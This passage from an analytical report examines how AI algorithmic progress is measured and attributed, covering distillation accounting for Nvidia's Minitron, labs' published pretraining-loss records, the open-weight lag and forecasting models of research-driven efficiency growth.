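Efficiency looks much more important below the frontier, partly because of how models are chosen for comparison. The smallest model that reaches a fixed score will have unusually good methods or data, because these have to make up for its lack of compute. Experiments on small models also cost less, and their developers can learn from stronger existing models, which the developer of the strongest model cannot do.

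Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% using 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% using 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction in compute. When Mertens and colleagues included models from small developers, the reduction was about 8,000-fold. They attribute Minitron's efficiency about equally to shared progress and to Nvidia's own methods.

But Nvidia did not train Minitron 4B from scratch. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, explain how they made it from Nemotron-4 15B, a model with 15.6 billion parameters:

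1. They ran a small sample of text through the large model and measured how active each part was.
2. They removed the least important parts, which is called pruning.
3. They trained the smaller model to match the large model's predicted probabilities.

Minitron 4B has 4.2 billion parameters and needed only 94 billion further tokens, which gives the study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP. Training the larger model, Nemotron-4 15B, on 8 trillion tokens had already taken about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 300 times as much. If that compute is included, Minitron 4B took about six times as much compute as Flan-UL2, rather than one-fiftieth as much.

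Attributing all of that compute to one small model would be unfair, because Nvidia also made an 8-billion-parameter model from the large model and could use the large model for other purposes. Muralidharan and colleagues calculate that their method reduced the compute needed to produce all three models by a factor of 1.8, compared with training each from scratch. This factor is far below 50 and is a better estimate of what the method saved Nvidia overall.

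The method did improve performance. The 8-billion-parameter Minitron scored 63.8% on MMLU, compared with 54.7% for an earlier Nvidia model of similar size that was trained on 40 times as many tokens. An analyst estimating how much compute the field needs for a given ability has to include the compute used to train the original large model, even though a developer that already has that model is right to ignore it when deciding whether to distil.

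Minitron 4B is also one of the models behind Nvidia's 61× factor, so the "developer-specific" half of the saving partly measures distillation. Nvidia later used the same approach to make a 4-billion-parameter model from an 8-billion-parameter one. According to *Minitron-SSM* (2025), the smaller model trained on 0.38 trillion tokens and the larger on 15 trillion. By the usual formula, the larger model took about 80 times as much compute.

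Other studies have the same difficulty. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues warn that distillation and large amounts of synthetic data may have strongly influenced the relationship they measured between compute and capability.

### Shared does not mean academic or open-source

The regression separates innovations by who used them, so a method's origin does not determine where its gain appears.

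| What happened | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|
| A university publishes a method and every developer adopts it | Shared progress |
| A company publishes a method and every developer adopts it | Shared progress |
| Several companies privately discover the same method at about the same time | Shared progress, if most developers use it |
| A company publishes a method that few others use | Developer-specific efficiency |
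| A company applies a university's method unusually well | Developer-specific efficiency |
| A company uses a method in only one of its models | Mostly model-specific effects |

Nvidia has the largest developer effect in the study, 61×, yet it published the Minitron method in detail and released the models' weights with example code. A substantial part of what explains the effect was therefore not secret, so the term "secret sauce" in the study's title is misleading for companies like Nvidia.

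The developer effects also cannot show how efficient academic groups are, because the baseline of small developers mixes non-profits with small companies and people who fine-tune existing models. If all the major companies use a method that small developers do not, it will raise all ten companies' factors, even if the method came from a university paper. To compare the sectors, an analyst would have to classify every developer by employer and exclude models built on another developer's model.

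### Reasoning models and later evidence

The sample ends in March 2025, before most reasoning models came out. Mertens and colleagues excluded the ten reasoning models they had because the data did not include the compute these models use to answer. Adding them lowered the estimated contribution of training compute to frontier progress, although it remained the largest factor.

Later that year, OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found better returns from post-training but had not yet learned how to scale it up, and that later models would probably use more compute again. Including experiments, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. A better model can therefore need a smaller final training run while its developer uses more compute to work out how to train it.

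No independent replication appears to have been published as of December 2026. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a March interview with Thompson, presents the same findings. A replication limited to open-weight models could fix several of the problems without access to company records. Researchers could count only active parameters, exclude known distilled models, and give every model the same practice on the test task before comparing scores.

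## What commercial labs discover and do not publish

Unpublished work inside companies is the largest gap in any account of algorithmic progress. Outsiders can estimate how much there is only indirectly, from the figures labs release, what their staff say, and how long rivals take to catch up. OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss shows a sharp acceleration in 2026, but not how much of the acceleration came from better methods. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has guessed that algorithmic progress amounts to about 4× per year. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, which corresponds to a lead in methods of roughly 1.4× to 2.2×.

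### How much the missing work could change a split

Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction covers only published methods. Measured by the natural logarithm of the total gain, the academic share is 36% if half of the transformer's gain is credited to the universities behind the attention mechanism. If companies also had private methods worth a further tenfold gain, the logarithm would rise from 8.12 to 10.42 and the academic share would fall to 28%. If the private methods were worth a hundredfold gain, the share would be 23%. Experiments on published methods can't rule out either case.

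An unpublished gain may come partly from academic research, since a lab can privately adapt an idea from a university paper. Private discoveries also overlap. If five companies each find the same 1.2× improvement, the field gains 1.2×, not the 2.5× that comes from multiplying the five together.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. He wanted developers to agree on limits to AI development based partly on this measure. OpenAI calculated the losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The losses are low because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model, which is a drop in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

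The table combines OpenAI's rounded figures with more exact ones from Anthropic's reply, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The last column uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Not given |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Not given |
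| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | Not given |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR with their colleague Tom Cunningham. They plotted each model's loss against its release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and fitted separate straight lines before and after a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

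The factor of seven depends on how the analyst draws the earlier line. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 per year. It then changed very little over the next two years, apart from GPT-4.5. A single slope for 2022 to 2025 therefore averages a large early drop with a long plateau. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit.

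### Compute, data and methods in a single number

A lower loss can come from more compute, better data or better algorithms, and OpenAI did not publish the training compute behind each model. Even the total gain in effective compute is unknown, because calculating it requires a scaling law for this particular sample of code.

Suppose loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is effective compute. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would then take (0.91/0.76)^(1/0.05), or about 37 times as much effective compute. With an exponent of −0.1, it would take about 6 times as much. The result also depends on the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove. If the floor were 0.5 and only the rest of the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.05, it would take about 9,000 times as much. OpenAI lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of its measure.

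If the 37-fold figure is right and physical compute grew tenfold between the two models, better methods and data account for a factor of 3.7, or 36% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If physical compute only tripled, they account for a factor of 12, or 70%. OpenAI could narrow this range a great deal by publishing each model's training compute. To separate the effect of data from that of algorithms, it would also have to train models with the old and new methods on the same data.

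OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. Because it groups the two together, its explanation also doesn't show outsiders how much each contributed. The company attributes a smaller part to automation, although AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that a backlog could explain the break. In this account, OpenAI failed for about two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and a large stock of unused compute in quick succession. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The timing fits, and the explanation requires no sudden increase in the rate of discovery. gw presents it as the hypothesis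 to beat, not an established fact.

If there was a backlog, the record can't be used to date discoveries. If a lab's methods improve by 2× per year but it trains no large new model for two years, it will show no progress and then a fourfold jump. Trend estimates based on released models have the same problem, though it matters less when the estimates average over many developers.

### Doubts about the measure itself

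OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the record may not correct for this. Loss is averaged per token, so if a new tokeniser divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.904 per new token is equivalent to 0.859 per old token. Without a correction, the change in units could explain some of the plateau after GPT-4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions this concern and the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that the held-out sample is small.

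Developers can avoid the tokeniser problem by reporting bits per byte, which measures loss against the size of the text instead of the number of tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested this when the company published a result for MAI-2 Base. The model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's sample, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are directly comparable because Microsoft has access to the sample and uses the same tokeniser, an arrangement Suleyman calls a special case. A gap in loss between two such models could show which company's methods are more efficient, but only if both companies also disclosed how much compute they used.

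Measuring loss on code also affects the comparison, because a developer that adds more code to its training data will probably reduce its loss on code faster than its loss on other text. OpenAI says it reported the figures it relies on most to judge its own progress, and accepts that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

### Gains that do not appear in the loss

The published record contains almost nothing on post-training, where much of the unpublished work takes place. GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers reward the successful attempts.

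Anthropic's models show the same pattern. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses, according to IT之家, but their capability scores are 130, 133 and 140. An analyst with only the loss curve would conclude that Anthropic had made almost no progress between the three releases.

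Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different data, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

Capability indexes show no break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. In a December research note, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example when they reason before answering. A company can improve either this ability or its loss without improving the other much. The researchers present the idea as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

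Kaplan also reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. GPT-4.5 took more than that, according to the hardware estimates in the previous section, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index in early 2025. Methods and data must therefore explain much of what the newer Claude models can do. But the figure is only an upper limit, it may not apply to the strongest models, and it doesn't show which of the methods Anthropic invented.

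### When a private method spreads

Private methods may reach other labs after a delay. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by the blogger nostalgebraist, separates the capability trend by company. Frontier models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models doubled similarly in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both changes.

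If so, OpenAI's advantage lasted about a year. In a regression like the one by Mertens and colleagues, the method would appear first as developer-specific efficiency and later as shared progress, even if neither company ever published it.

METR explained Anthropic's acceleration differently after an investigation with deep access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3× to 3×. METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems that help with research. The two explanations would lead to different forecasts, and there is too little public evidence to choose between them. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions.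 The acceleration is also much easier to see when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

Company leaders sometimes describe the pace of private discovery. In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds many "compute multipliers", his term for what this report calls compute-equivalent gains. He described them as often small (about 1.2×), sometimes medium-sized (about 2×) and occasionally very large (about 10×).

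Amodei's team estimated in 2020 that algorithmic progress was about 1.68× per year. In 2025 Amodei guessed that the figure had risen to about 4×, and added that the older estimate did not include efficiency and hardware. The 4× may therefore include gains that most trend studies would exclude.

If the individual multipliers combined in full, eight discoveries of 1.2× would produce more than a fourfold gain, and one such discovery every month would produce nearly 9× per year, before counting any medium or large ones. Either labs make fewer small discoveries than "many" suggests, or the gains overlap. Overlap is plausible, because Gundlach and colleagues found a good deal of it among just four changes to the transformer.

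Steven Byrnes suspects that the 4× also counts some gains twice, such as when engineers restore speed that a cluster lost as it grew. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose chips drop from 60% to 40% of their theoretical speed and then return to 60%. The company might call the recovery a 1.5× algorithmic gain. If it tripled its number of chips in the meantime, its useful compute also tripled, but multiplying the 1.5× gain by the threefold increase in chips gives 4.5×.

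New hardware can cause the same error. Byrnes imagines a company switching to a chip that supports lower-precision arithmetic. Its staff adapt the training method so that the model performs almost as well, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. The company might count the saving as algorithmic progress, though an outsider would attribute it to the hardware.

Byrnes adds that such optimisation is limited, because a company that already uses 40% of its chips' speed can gain at most another 2.5×. Optimisation can therefore contribute to a 4× gain in one year, but not year after year unless new hardware keeps creating new problems to solve.

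The objection is weaker on the long-run total. Byrnes reads Amodei as implying a gain of at least about 3,000× over seven years, and doubts this because better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, probably gave less than 10×. But Amodei writes that progress has sped up. If the rate was 1.68× per year from 2018 to 2020 and then rose steadily to 4× in 2025, the total would be about 330×. Chinchilla scaling, better data and methods for long texts could account for a good part of that. Byrnes considered a similar reply from commenters and thought it too generous to Amodei.

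Amodei runs a lab, so his account is good evidence that leading labs have many methods outsiders have not seen. His 4× figure is much weaker evidence because he offers it as a guess and doesn't list the methods behind it. It also covers whatever companies find useful, regardless of where they got it.

### Turning a lag into a lead

The time other developers take to catch up gives a rough limit on the advantage closed labs get from private methods. If methods improve by a factor of m per year and open-weight models are t years behind, that advantage is about m^t. With a six-month lag, it is about 1.7× (3^0.5) if methods improve 3× per year and 3.2× (10^0.5) if they improve 10× per year.

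In most measurements, the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by less than six months. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly from Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months, or about 7 points. The lag was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

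| Lag | Lead if progress is 3× per year | Lead if progress is 10× per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (October 2025) | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 4 months (May 2026) | 1.4× | 2.2× |
| 6 months | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| 7 months (furniture assembly) | 1.9× | 3.8× |

The rate of progress is very uncertain. Anson Ho's 80% interval is 2× to 50× per year, so a four-month lag corresponds to a lead of between 1.3× and 3.7×.

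Most of the narrowing in the lag between closed models and the open models that match them happened before 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, about 16 months after its release. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

### Why the lead may be larger or smaller

The simple calculation assumes that the followers' compute is also t years behind. In general, the lead in methods is:

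(m · c)^t / K

Here c is the yearly growth in training compute and K is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. Suppose m is 3, c is 4 and the lag is four months. The leader is then ahead by 12^(1/3), or 2.3×, in effective compute. If both trained with the same physical compute, better methods account for the whole 2.3×. If the leader used five times as much, dividing 2.3 by 5 gives 0.46, so the follower's methods are more than twice as efficient as the leader's.

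The simple figure is therefore an upper limit only when the leader's compute advantage is at least as large as the lag implies. Outsiders can rarely check this. DeepSeek published enough to estimate the compute behind DeepSeek-V3, but OpenAI has never disclosed how much it used for GPT-4o.

Distillation distorts the estimate in the other direction. It shortens the lag by giving followers some of the results of private methods without revealing the methods. According to Epoch AI's page on open-weight models, its April 2026 newsletter *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether Chinese and open-model companies can compete through techniques such as distillation. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes calls in Washington for stricter measures against distillation to preserve the American lead.

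Closed labs can also hold models back, which makes their lead look shorter than it is. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If a closed lab's best model is always four months old when the public first sees it, a measured lag of four months means an actual lag of eight. An eight-month lead is a factor of 2.1 if progress is 3× per year, or 4.6 if it is 10× per year.

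The result also depends on how the analyst measures the delay. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches each new open model to the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. By this rule, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because its match was GPT-5.4. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the same index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. The 3.4 months is the age of the matched model, and open developers could need much longer to reach 60.

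Public benchmarks may also overstate how close open models are to the frontier. Interconnects AI suspects that a popular index has become less representative of the frontier, and that open models are no closer to it than before. It expects them to stay close in coding, where developers have plenty of public code and can check automatically whether an answer works.

Even a perfect estimate of the lead would not provide most of the information needed to divide progress by source. Almost all of the leading open-weight models come from companies, so the lead compares one group of commercial labs with another. It also leaves out any private method that both groups have discovered. If every major developer has the same unpublished way of filtering data, that method adds nothing to anyone's lead, however much compute it saves. The lead could therefore be 1.4× even if unpublished methods reduce the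 compute needed by 10× or more.

### Whether labs publish less than before

No study appears to have measured how many of their methods commercial labs keep private each year. The gaps in model reports since GPT-4 and the scarcity of released training code suggest that secrecy has increased. The fall in companies' share of the most-cited papers is weaker evidence of the same trend.

People inside and outside the labs treat the recent disclosures as exceptions. Kaplan writes, "Labs rarely share this kind of data", and the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* calls such figures closely guarded trade secrets. OpenAI hesitated to publish because the figures show competitors where it stands.

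OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all released loss figures within a few weeks of each other, which is a real change, but they did not release their methods. A competitor can learn from these figures that a loss of 0.76 is possible, but not how to achieve it. An analyst can see that something improved but cannot trace the idea to a first paper or a researcher's previous employer.

Stock-market listings could either increase or reduce disclosure. Anthropic, which began trading in November 2026, disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed the pretraining of a new model by more than a month. As Tech Trenches points out, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so a prospectus is more reliable than a social media post. But the same risk can discourage a company from disclosing anything it doesn't have to. Mowshowitz expected securities law to prevent Anthropic from publishing its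 loss curve before 14 December, but Kaplan published it on 4 December.

Some companies publish their methods in detail. Meta's report on Llama 3 and DeepSeek's on DeepSeek-V3 were detailed enough for Barnett to trace 36 techniques, and Nvidia explained how it made its Minitron models. Patel and Han (2026) compared old and new recipes and datasets in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, and could find a new public model recipe and a new public dataset for every year from 2019 to 2025. Commercial secrecy therefore hasn't stopped the public state of the art from advancing.

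That experiment suggests another way to estimate the private share. Public recipes and datasets together improved efficiency by 1.57× per year. If the field as a whole improved by 3× per year, public work would account for log 1.57/log 3, or 41%, of the progress, and the other 59% might be private. At 10× per year, the private share would be 80%.

These percentages overstate how much progress comes from unpublished methods, because the remainder includes much more than secrets. Patel and Han used only small training runs and did not study post-training, so their calculation would count a published method as private if its benefit appears only in large runs. To get a usable estimate, researchers would need to train a model with the best public recipe at the scale of a leading closed model and compare the two at equal compute. Few organisations outside the large labs have the budget for this,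 and the closed lab would have to reveal how much compute it used.

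## What forecasts miss when they use a single trend

AI forecasts usually treat algorithmic progress as a single growth rate, either for the leading developer or for the whole world. A single rate is reasonable for predicting how good the best model will be in a year or two, but it can't show how far behind other developers will be, or what happens if one source of progress speeds up while another shrinks. A forecast with separate rates for commercial labs, academic groups and open-source projects could show both, although nobody has measured most of the numbers it needs.

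### Two ways to project efficiency

The simplest projection is an exponential:

A(t) = A₀e^(gt)

A single-trend forecast uses A = A₀e^(gt), where A is algorithmic efficiency, A₀ is its starting value, t is time in years and g is the growth rate. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, g is ln 3, or about 1.10. The formula then gives an efficiency 27 times higher after three years, regardless of any change in research budgets.

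The other common approach makes growth depend on research. It comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

g = θ · A^(−β) · X^λ

- X is the research input, such as spending, staff or compute.
- θ is how productive research is.
- λ is how much extra input helps.
- β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

If research input X stays constant, efficiency A grows more slowly as it rises. Growth is steady only when rising research input offsets this slowdown, which happens when the growth rate of efficiency, g, equals λ/β times the growth rate of X. If λ and β are equal, developers have to triple their research input every year to keep tripling efficiency every year.

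### What three forecasting models assume

AI 2027 is an April 2025 scenario about very rapid AI development. One of its supporting documents, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when the leading company will have an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of the two methods used extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the time horizon was doubling about every 4.5 months.

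Algorithmic progress matters in their forecast mainly when AI begins to speed up research. They assume algorithmic progress made up half of all AI progress in 2024, so AI tools that made it 15% faster would make overall progress about 7.5% faster. They also add a gap of about 1.2 months between a company's internal and public models, which accounts for unreleased models but not for who invented the methods.

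*AI 2027* places rival companies 3 to 9 months behind a fictional leader called OpenBrain. If efficiency improves 3× per year and the whole lag comes from methods, the leader's methods are 1.3 to 2.3 times as efficient. The scenario sets this lag directly instead of calculating it from what OpenBrain keeps secret. Some of the growth rates were also rough. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic calls it implausible that algorithmic efficiency would keep growing exponentially after 2028, even at a reduced 1.5× per year. The forecaster responsible replies that the 1.5× figure was a quick guess with little effect on the median.

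The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced these forecasts in December 2025 and uses a growth formula of the second kind. Its research input combines the leading project's human coders, AI coders, experiment compute and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model also implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms.

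With one forecaster's median settings, the new model moved the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of this delay to a smaller effect from early AI automation. Part of that change corrected the old model, in which efficiency would grow twice as fast forever if AI permanently doubled research productivity, as though ideas never became harder to find. Adding experiment compute to the model accounts for about another year, and slower projected growth in the leading project's compute and staff for one more.

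Assumptions about research input can therefore move a forecast by years, even with little new evidence. But none of these changes separated the leading project's own ideas from those it takes from elsewhere. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecast slightly, and its main milestone still depends on what the leading company would choose to do.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of AI and the whole economy. Its research input is total spending on software research, and efficiency has a ceiling. When efficiency is halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, it grows half as fast as it would without the ceiling. An imaginary planner makes every investment decision for the benefit of consumers, which let GATE's developers avoid potentially arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete.

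GATE has one level of software efficiency for everybody, and a dollar spent at a university counts the same as a dollar spent at a company. Users can switch on a setting in which the planner ignores some of the wider benefits of research and so spends too little on it. This changes the amount of research, but no developer gets a method that others lack.

The 2024 trend study makes a similar assumption, that all labs have equally good software at a given date. Anson Ho of Epoch AI now calls that assumption "clearly false".

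### A model with three sources

A simple alternative divides the growth rate into three parts:

g = g_lab + g_acad + g_open

Each part follows the research formula, with its own inputs:

g_i = θ_i · A^(−β) · R_i^a · E_i^b

Here R_i is the number of researchers at source i, E_i is its experiment compute, and a and b are how much each of these helps. Each source also has a published fraction, p_i, which is the share of its progress that outsiders can use. A follower who depends entirely on published work improves at this rate:

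g_follower = p_lab · g_lab + p_acad · g_acad + p_open · g_open

In this illustrative example with invented shares, efficiency improves 3× per year in total, and 60% of the growth rate comes from methods that labs keep private.

| Source | Share of growth rate | Published fraction | Yearly gain for the leader | Yearly gain for the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial labs | 75% | 20% | 2.28× | 1.18× |
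| Academic groups | 15% | 100% | 1.18× | 1.18× |
| Open-source projects | 10% | 100% | 1.12× | 1.12× |
| All | 100% | 40% | 3.0× | 1.55× |

The follower's total efficiency gain is 3^0.4, or about 1.55× per year. After three years the leader is 27 times as efficient as at the start and the follower 3.7 times. A forecast that applied the leader's 3× per year to both would therefore overstate the follower's gain by a factor of about 7.

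The gap grows this large only if the methods stay private for all three years. If every private method leaks after one year, the gap stops growing at 3^0.6, or 1.9×, so the delay matters as much as the private share. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, a gap of roughly 1.4× at this rate of progress. With 60% of progress private, methods would have to leak after about seven months to keep the gap at that level. The true delay could be longer, because the companies behind open-weight models also do their own research.

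The next table changes one part of the example at a time and keeps each new rate constant for three years.

| Change | Leader's yearly gain | Follower's yearly gain | Gap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0× | 1.55× | 7.2× |
| Labs publish nothing | 3.0× | 1.3× | 12× |
| Labs' contribution halves | 2.0× | 1.4× | 2.7× |
| Labs' contribution doubles | 6.8× | 1.8× | 52× |
| Academic contribution halves | 2.8× | 1.4× | 7.2× |

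### If labs publish less

If labs stop publishing, the leader's rate in the table stays at 3× per year, but the follower's yearly gain falls from 1.55× to 1.3×. A forecaster who follows only the best models would miss the follower's slowdown.

Secrecy could slow the leaders too. In the table, a single leader has every private method, but in practice several labs compete and hide methods from each other. Suppose two labs each discover half of the private methods, with no overlap. Each then benefits from 70% of the total growth rate and improves by 2.2× per year instead of 3×. If both stop publishing, each benefits from 62.5% and improves by 2.0×. If their discoveries overlap, each lab loses less, but the duplicated research adds nothing to the total.

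### If compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only research input. If λ equals β and the growth of experiment compute falls from 3× to 1.7× per year (half as fast on a logarithmic scale), algorithmic progress eventually slows from 3× to 1.7× per year as well. The paper acknowledges that treating compute as the only input rules out rapid progress from research labour alone, and an appendix considers adding human researchers.

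A compute slowdown need not affect every source of algorithmic progress equally. Barnett found that about half of the techniques in two leading open models needed no more hardware than a single server. If a slowdown halves only the labs' contribution, total progress falls to 2.0× per year, compared with 1.7× if it halves the contribution from every source. After five years, efficiency would be 31 times higher in the first case and 16 times higher in the second.

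A more basic difficulty is that better methods and more compute may not be interchangeable. As Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, forecasters usually write:

C = A · T

Forecasters calculate algorithmic efficiency (A) as C/T, where C is capability and T is training compute, much as economists estimate productivity as the growth that labour and capital don't explain.

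Cunningham and colleagues consider this formula misspecified, because Gundlach and colleagues' experiments showed that the largest gains grow with the size of the training run. To show how much this could matter, they give an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

In this version, better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A is 100 and T is 10. Capability is then 10 × 10 = 100, and doubling A to 200 doesn't change it. Doubling T to 20 raises capability to 400. In the usual formula, doubling either one would double capability.

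Suppose methods are better than the available compute can exploit, and compute grows fourfold every year. Capability then grows 16-fold per year, so capability per unit of compute (C/T) grows fourfold, and a forecaster would report algorithmic progress of 4× per year. If compute stopped growing, C/T would stop growing immediately, even if researchers kept inventing at the same rate.

This problem of scale also affects the comparison of sources. A published method that works only in very large runs doesn't help a group that can't afford one. The published fraction therefore overstates what small developers gain.

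The mix of research could also change. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because compute was growing. If compute faced a lasting limit, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. The academic share of progress could then rise, which would make past shares a poor guide.

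### If AI speeds up research inside labs first

AI that helps with research can create a feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models and those models help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute if the product of three numbers were greater than 1:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. They use 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
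2. The proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the number they know least about.
3. The response of capability to efficiency, which they put at about 6.5 points on the index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency.

The second number would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%. After Anthropic's models had gained 16 points, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is probably getting stronger.

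The conclusion depends heavily on the chosen trend. With Anson Ho's best guess of 10× per year instead of 3×, the return to research would be ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the rough figure of 9%.

The threshold also depends on where progress comes from. If a quarter comes from universities and open-source projects that the labs' AI systems don't speed up, the threshold rises from 15% to about 21%. It would fall again as the labs' share of progress grew. Cunningham and colleagues don't separate these sources in their calculation. They also still use the product A · T, because the third number would otherwise require efficiency estimates at several scales. They acknowledge this limitation.

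In the three-source example, doubling the labs' contribution raises total progress to 6.8× per year, whereas doubling a single trend would give 9×. The follower also improves faster than before, at 1.8× per year, but falls further behind, with a gap of 52× after three years. This assumes outsiders can't use the same AI tools. Labs sell access to many of their models, so the real gap would probably be smaller. Still, labs have the most compute to run such models on research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

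AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two processes each use half the resources at first and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the whole becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. Labs will probably automate the work that is easiest to check, such as making code run faster. If progress elsewhere depends on ideas that AI can't yet supply, adding up separate contributions will overstate the total gain.

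### If academic funding falls

Halving the academic contribution in the example reduces the leader's three-year gain from 27× to 21×, and the follower's from 3.7× to 2.9×. The gap between them stays at 7.2× because both used the academic work. A funder who looked only at the gap between leading labs and everyone else would see no harm from the cut.

The indirect effects could be larger but would take longer. Fewer doctoral students now would mean fewer experienced researchers at labs several years from now, so in the model, a fall in academic staff would eventually reduce R_lab too. A trend fitted to past years would not predict this. Nobody appears to have estimated how much it would affect algorithmic progress.

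### Whether followers catch up

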